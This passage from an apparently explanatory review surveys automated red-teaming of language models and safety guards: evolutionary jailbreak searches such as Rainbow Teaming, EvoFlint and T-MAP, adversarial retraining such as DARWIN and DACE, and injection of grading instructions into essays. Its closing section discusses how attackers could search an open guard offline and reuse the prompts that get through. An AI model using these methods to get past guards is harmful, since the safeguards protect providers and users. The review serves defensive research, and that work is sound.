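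Shelar and Desell found a clearer difference when they traced high-scoring prompts back to their starting topics. With embeddings and chains, the 21 species whose best prompts scored at least 0.9 covered 20 topics. With implication and chains, 70 ungrouped prompts scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from the same starting prompt. The two versions had the same median fitness, so a tester who looked only at the scores would have missed this difference.

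### EvoFlint's archive of conversations

The searches described so far send a single message and score the result. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) evolves plans for conversations of up to ten turns. A plan lists several phases, each with an aim and a turn limit, and a language model writes the messages. Crossover can insert a phase from one plan into another.

EvoFlint scores each plan by how often it leads to a violation and by the most severe response it produces. The severity score helps guide the search when no trial fully succeeds, because a plan that gets a partial answer ranks above one that gets only refusals.

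The archive has fixed cells for six risk categories but none for attack styles. Within a category, the program measures a plan's novelty as its average embedding distance from its nearest neighbours. For example, a plan with neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has a novelty of 0.2. The program also ranks each plan's success and severity against those of its neighbours. It admits a new plan unless a stored one is better on both novelty and local rank. A moderately successful plan of a new kind can therefore stay in the archive, while a tenth copy of a strong plan has little chance of staying.

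After five generations against GPT-4o, EvoFlint's archive held 39 plans, with 4 to 10 in each category. These plans succeeded on 98.7% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, 94.3% against Qwen3-32B, 59.7% against GPT-5.4 and 35.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average across the four models was 72.1%, compared with 44.0% for X-Teaming, which makes new conversation plans for each request, and 20.8% for TAP.

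These figures show that the plans work on many requests, but they don't show whether the plans differ from one another. Qiao and colleagues set out to test whether the conversations varied in wording and structure, but they report no measure of either kind of variety. The clearest evidence of breadth is the breakdown by risk category. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate was 35.8% overall, but 91% for cybercrime and 0% for chemical and biological harms. The zero could mean that the model resists such requests well or that five generations were too few.

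### Comparisons with rewriting

Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, using the same language model to write prompts for both. Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts with a Self-BLEU of 0.51, and PAIR produced 2,000 with a Self-BLEU of 0.74 (lower means more varied). According to Llama Guard, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 of the requests and PAIR on 11. According to the benchmark's own classifier, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on only 7 and PAIR on 1.

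PAIR's higher overlap is partly a result of the design. It wrote 20 prompts for each request instead of 10, and prompts for the same request share words. Rainbow Teaming, unlike PAIR, also received ten different styles to aim for.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, PAIR and Rainbow Teaming started from the same original prompts, so their coverage can also be compared. The set enlarged by PAIR covered 32% to 37% of the grid, depending on the target, while Rainbow Teaming's covered 40% to 66%. Rainbow Teaming led by only three percentage points on Llama but by 34 on Gemma. Wang and colleagues used PAIR to enlarge the training data, and they don't present the results as a comparison at equal budgets.

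*T-MAP* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its targets were AI agents based on GPT-5-mini, each connected to one of five sets of tools: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser or a file system. The archive had 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight attack styles. Every method had 100 rounds of three prompts for each set of tools, except a baseline that wrote one prompt per cell.

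The researchers counted a cell as a success only if its best prompt made the agent complete a harmful action. They also counted how many different sequences of tool calls led to such actions. The table shows averages over the five sets of tools.

| Method | New prompts build on | Cells with a completed action | Different successful sequences | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | Nothing | 1.9% | 1.2 | 0.33 |
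| Repeated fresh attempts | Nothing | 10.0% | 6.0 | 0.32 |
| Iterative refinement | Feedback on the cell's own prompt | 15.6% | 9.2 | 0.30 |
| Standard evolution | A strong prompt from another cell | 32.5% | 12.8 | 0.45 |
| T-MAP | Both | 57.8% | 21.8 | 0.25 |

Iterative refinement is the method most like PAIR, and standard evolution follows Rainbow Teaming. Evolution succeeded in about 21 of the 64 cells and refinement in about 10. Evolution also found more distinct successful sequences, but by a smaller margin. Refinement found nearly one distinct sequence per successful cell, while evolution found about three for every five. When evolution carried a strong prompt from one cell to another, the same actions often came with it. Some repetition is normal as successes accumulate, since the easiest sequences turn up first.

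Self-BLEU gives a different ranking. Evolution's prompts overlapped the most, even more than those of the baseline that almost never succeeded. This is because the researchers calculated Self-BLEU over all 64 prompts, whether or not they worked. The count of successful sequences is more informative here, because prompts that the target refuses don't reveal any failures, however varied they are.

T-MAP did best on every measure. Its prompts were less alike, with an average embedding similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.52 for each other method. It combines evolution with feedback from a model that works out why a strong prompt in another cell succeeded and why the current cell's prompt fell short. It also records which tool calls tend to work after one another. Without the record of tool calls, the share of successful cells fell from 58.4% to 45.7%, and without the feedback analysis it fell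 to 49.8%.

Standard evolution's lead over refinement is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds, evolution averaged about 22%, refinement about 15% and T-MAP about 55%. With the web browser, refinement beat evolution, 6.2% to 1.6%. The results therefore support combining an archive with feedback much more strongly than they support evolution alone.

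The results also depend on the model that writes the prompts. In the code-execution setting, T-MAP succeeded in 56.2% of cells with DeepSeek-V3.2 but in only 18.8% to 32.8% with four other models. Standard evolution with DeepSeek reached 48.4%, higher than T-MAP with any of those four, so a better prompt-writing model can matter more than a better search method.

None of these comparisons targeted a guard. A guard produces no tool calls or responses, so a tester counting the different ways it fails would instead have to group the texts it missed.

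### Does a grid find only the variety its designers wrote into it?

A grid with ten attack styles can't record an eleventh as a separate style. A prompt in a new style either goes into a cell whose label doesn't fit or loses its place to a more ordinary prompt with a higher score. Mitra's six strategies came from published attacks, so the search could find new combinations of them but no new strategies.

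The labels can also exaggerate variety. Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before it writes the prompt, partly because classifiers can assign prompts to the wrong cell, and it puts the finished prompt there whether or not the prompt has the intended style. In the test without the similarity filter, success rose to 99% while the prompts became far more alike. *T-MAP* raises the same concern about agents, since an attacker could fill much of a grid by presenting one sequence of actions in different styles.

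However, T-MAP's results are evidence that a search using a grid can find variety that the grid's axes don't measure. Neither axis concerned the order of tool calls, yet T-MAP found more distinct successful sequences of calls than any other method. The record of tool calls can't account for most of this variety, because T-MAP found 21.4 sequences on average without it and 23.9 with it. Counting a kind of difference that the grid doesn't define is a useful check for any archive.

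EvoFlint keeps a fixed axis only for risk categories. This is reasonable because developers usually know which kinds of harm they need to test but can't list every way of asking. It uses embedding distance instead of a designers' list to determine which plans are different, but someone still has to choose the embedding model that defines similarity. Shelar and Desell's experiment shows how much the definition matters. Changing it while keeping the same grouping method reduced the number of species from 55 to 2.

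A direct test would be to remove a known style from the grid and see whether the search still finds prompts in that style. If it rarely does, the objection is right about that search, and the archive shows only how the target responds to the listed styles. There seems to be no such published test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles could change their scores, but leave a systematic comparison of lists to future work.

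## Do guards improve when trained on the prompts a search finds?

When a search finds harmful prompts that a guard misses, developers can train the guard on those prompts to correct the faults they reveal.

### From one round of training to a cycle

The simplest repair is to train the guard once on a fixed set of prompts the search has found. Suppose the toy football guard fails to flag "Who won the two-all thriller at the stadium?" Training on that sentence and others like it should teach the guard to flag them. But the retrained guard will have other weaknesses, which the old prompts may not reveal. It might still miss messages about "the derby", or it might now flag every mention of a stadium, including those about concerts.

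A cycle of training looks for these new errors:

1. Search: a program looks for texts that the current guard gets wrong.
2. Label: a person or a model confirms what each text really asks for.
3. Retrain: developers train the guard on the labelled texts, usually mixed with ordinary ones.
4. Search again: the program starts a new search against the retrained guard.

The labels need checking because if a mutation turns a football message into one about baking and the label stays the same, a guard trained on it would learn to classify baking messages as football.

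*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows this cycle closely, retraining the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard over 20 rounds to produce DARWIN-Guard. Its attack program has a pool of strategies for disguising requests, which grew from 50 to 200. New strategies came from public sources and from crossover and mutation of existing ones. In each round, the program disguises harmful and harmless prompts and looks for versions that the current guard misclassifies. Each version inherits the original prompt's label, provided a separate language model confirms that the request hasn't changed.

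The cycle of searching for prompts and training the guard on them stalls if the search never succeeds. *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports this problem in a system that trains an attacker model and a guard against each other. Without initial training, the attacker's rewrites rarely worked, so nearly all earned zero reward and the attacker had nothing to learn from. The researchers first had to train the attacker on about 4,000 examples of rewritten requests.

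Some studies retrain the language model instead of a guard. *Peer Pressure* reports that a trained guard in front of an unchanged model reduced the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%, and warns against comparing this reduction with figures for retrained language models.

### Does repeating the search help?

Qi and colleagues compared their full cycle with simpler versions that had the same budget and number of training examples. The table shows average recall across nine benchmarks of harmful prompts.

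| Training | Recall |
|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
| Once, on prompts from the final 200-strategy attacker | 89.6% |
| New prompts each round, fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New prompts each round, fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool that ignores feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Full cycle | 95.0% |

Training once produced nearly half of the total gain. Generating new prompts against each version of the guard, using the same 200 strategies, added 2.9 points, and letting the strategies evolve in response to the guard added another 2.5. The training settings list a single random seed, so some of these smaller differences may be due to chance.

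The model card, ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN Guard*, reports a smaller improvement, from 85.9% to 91.6% on twelve benchmarks. It leaves out S-Eval, where the paper reports a rise from 52% to 90%. The results also differ on benchmarks that both sources include. On JailbreakHub, for example, recall rises from 80.4% to 95.2% in the paper but only to 83.2% on the card, so the released guard may not be the version tested in the paper.

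*Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence for repeated searching. The team, at Palo Alto Networks, retrained Protect AI's prompt injection detector. GPT-4o writes new attacks based on old ones, and those the detector misses become seeds for the next round. Some versions of the method also paraphrase the prompts or change their punctuation and format. In the reported results, the search ran against the original detector in every round, so HASTE as tested is closer to one-off training on prompts collected over several rounds.

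The best version raised accuracy on held-out prompts from 82.1% to 94.4%. But a version that only paraphrased attacks, without using the detector's mistakes as seeds, reached 94.1%. Using those mistakes helped compared with plain generation, which made no progress after five rounds and needed ten to reach 92.8%.

### Held-out prompts and fresh searches

Developers can test a retrained model on prompts held out from the original search or run a new search against it. Samvelyan and colleagues did both in 2024, and the two tests gave very different results. They ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. They fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,200 of them and kept the other 300 for testing.

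| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Fresh Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| PAIR | 14% | 0% |

The held-out prompts came from the same program, with the same risk categories and attack styles, so the model had already been trained on many like them. The fresh search could look for weaknesses that the fine-tuning had missed. It still succeeded far less often than before, so the fine-tuning did help, but much less than the held-out test suggested.

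A later example shows an even larger gap. MAGIC alternately trains an attacker model and a language model. According to figures reprinted in *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), it reduced the success rate of a fixed set of disguised prompts against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3%. When Qi and colleagues ran their evolving attacker against the released MAGIC model, the attacker succeeded on every request, with an average of 2.8 queries. The two tests used different requests and judges, but that could hardly explain so large a difference.

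Qi and colleagues also ran new searches against their own guard. They saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages and tested every attacker against every guard, with up to 60 queries per request. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, but newer attackers still found errors. The attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the guard saved when the strategy pool had 50.

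HASTE has no such test, so its results don't show how the retrained detector would withstand a new search.

A low success rate within the cycle can also be misleading, because the attacker may have become worse. MAGIC's attacker succeeded against its own defender only 3.8% of the time at the end of training, but its average success rate on four other models had fallen to 14%, from 44% halfway through training. The attacker had settled on a few kinds of rewrite, as in an evolutionary search whose population fills up with copies. DACE's more varied attacker succeeded against the same MAGIC defender 16.3% of the time.

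DACE, which also trains a language model, rewards its attacker for using neglected combinations of 12 risk categories and ten attack styles. It also stores successful attacks and replays them, so that the defender doesn't forget how to resist them. If a stored attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated success rate is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

An attack with one success and no failures has an estimated success rate of 2/3, and one later failure lowers this to 1/2. With eight successes and no failures, the estimate is 0.9. The program reduces both counts each round because old results are less informative about a defender that has since changed. It mostly replays attacks with high estimates, but sometimes retests those with uncertain estimates. Attackers from earlier rounds succeeded against later defenders at most 1.9% of the time, so later training had not undone the defender's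 resistance to them.

### What happens to harmless text?

A guard trained on disguised harmful prompts can learn to flag the disguise instead of the request. Qi and colleagues tested this by removing harmless prompts from the training data. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each version of the guard let through from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and from JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones.

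| Training | PIQA | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full DARWIN-Guard | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Without disguised harmless prompts | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| Without the harmless branch | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both reduced versions caught more harmful prompts than the full one, so they would have scored higher on a test that measured only recall. Nine out of ten training examples in the full version were harmless. DARWIN-Guard still flagged a fifth of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, although YuFeng-XGuard flagged about twice as many.

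In HASTE, most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The original detector passed only 70.4% of the harmless held-out prompts, and the best retrained versions passed 90.3%. The original already caught 93% to 98% of each kind of attack, so it had little room to improve there. When the researchers altered the wording, punctuation and format of the held-out prompts, retraining raised the share of harmless ones that passed from 27.6% to as much as 90.3%. But detection of role-play attacks fell from 98.4% to 88.2% in the same versions, so the gain came partly from the detector flagging less text overall.

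These results also cast doubt on how well HASTE's search evaded the detector. Chen and colleagues report that their most effective search reduced the original detector's accuracy from 95.9% to 31.8%, and they attribute the drop to missed attacks. But they say half the test data was harmless, and the detector wrongly flagged most of the altered harmless prompts in the held-out test, so false alarms may explain some of the drop.

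DACE had little effect on how often the models answered harmless requests. On two benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B answered the same share or slightly more, while Llama 3.1 8B's share fell from 99.2% to 96.0% on one and from 90.8% to 89.4% on the other. After the Rainbow Teaming fine-tuning, Llama 2's scores for helpfulness, mathematics and general knowledge each fell slightly. Those tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that look like attacks.

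### Does the protection extend to other attacks?

Qi and colleagues excluded some families of attack from training, then used them to disguise 100 new requests. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the guard at the 50-strategy stage and 26% against the final guard. Against a guard trained with a pool that never grew, the rate was 49%. Training therefore also improved protection against attacks it had not included, although about a quarter of the new prompts still got past the final guard, even without a search against it.

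Yu and colleagues ran several other attacks against the models trained with DACE. The table shows the attacks' success rates on HarmBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 25.6% | 12.2% | 26.7% | 5.6% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 10.3% | 20.6% | 2.2% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 17.8% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 33.4% | 45.9% | 10.0% |
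| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 22.2% | 34.7% | 7.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 42.8% | 59.7% | 22.8% |

Every attack succeeded less often after training, including the genetic algorithm AutoDAN, but the rewriting method AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on more than two in five requests against Qwen. DACE trains only on single messages, and it protected less well against attacks that unfold over a conversation. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns, still succeeded on 79.1% of requests against Qwen, down from 94.9% before training.

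The size of DACE's improvement also depends on the judge. Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward. When it also judged the results, the success rate of unchanged HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 25.0% to 0.9%, but with GPT-4o as the judge, it fell only from 25.6% to 12.2%. The two tests may have used somewhat different requests, and the model may also have learned to write responses that Qwen3Guard accepts. Yu and colleagues found that DACE still beat MAGIC with two other judges, but that doesn't show how large the improvement was.

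*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tested its method on attacks that people had written for a real system. It studied a language model that grades essays, which students can try to manipulate by inserting instructions to award a high mark. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and evolves two sets of prompts in turn. It improves the attack prompts against the best detection prompt so far, then improves the detection prompts against the best attack. A language model reads the errors and suggests the changes. The score for a detection prompt combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of harmless essays it passes.

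The researchers developed the prompts on 50 essays written by GPT, then tested them on 143 student submissions that contained attacks and 100 that didn't. AEGIS caught 20 percentage points more of the attacks than the best earlier defence, but passed two percentage points fewer of the harmless essays. All the student attacks had already evaded an earlier defence, which may have put similar defences at a disadvantage. The researchers ran new searches during development, but these final figures come from a fixed set of attacks on a single task.

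### A guard updated in production

Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, retrains its commercial guard when it finds a new weakness. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of updates to a guard with 1.7 billion parameters. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so this is the vendor's own account.

The new examples come from customers, security staff and live traffic, not from an evolutionary search. To find unfamiliar topics, the system measures each conversation's average embedding distance from its ten nearest training examples. It groups the most distant ones, and staff review any group of at least 30. Once they confirm a weakness, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category such as gambling, the harmless examples cover the same topic, so the guard doesn't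 learn to flag every mention of it.

Ming and colleagues report that updating the guard takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff having to take over, while the manual process had handled three or four a month. On the six threats covered by the updates, the guard beat fixed guards with up to 9 billion parameters. It had trained on those threats, so the comparison mainly shows the value of updating a guard, not that this guard is better in general. They also report that the guard kept its general ability to screen text. They don't describe a new automated search against the updated guard, so their results are better evidence that a guard can be repaired quickly than that it will resist new attacks.

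### Can hardening end the contest?

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argued in 2026 that any finite set of guardrails can be bypassed. The football guard shows why this is plausible. People can refer to a match by a nickname, a result, a hint or an agreed code, and no training set can contain every such reference.

The experiments are consistent with this view. Retraining usually made fresh searches less successful but rarely stopped them. Qi and colleagues' evolving attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests against four language models that had already been trained against attackers. These results give little reason to expect that a few more rounds of training would remove every bypass, though they can't prove that every possible guard has one.

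But a bypass may still be hard for an attacker to find. Suppose retraining reduces the chance that a prompt gets past a hosted guard from 10% to 0.5%, and the provider suspends an account after 20 blocked prompts. If attempts are independent, an attacker's chance of success before suspension falls from 88% to about 10%. With ten accounts, that chance rises to 63%, so retraining works best when the provider also makes new accounts hard to get.

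So far, the measured attacks have needed few queries. Against the four retrained language models, the same attacker averaged between 2.8 and 20.6 queries per request, depending on the model. The most resistant model took about seven times as many queries as the least resistant, but even 20 queries is few for an automated program.

The benefit of retraining also depends on where the search takes place. Anyone who downloads an open guard can search it privately, without risking account suspension, and then use the successful templates on a service that runs the same guard. Retraining can't prevent that search, but if the service updates its guard quickly, the attacker gets fewer successful requests from each search.
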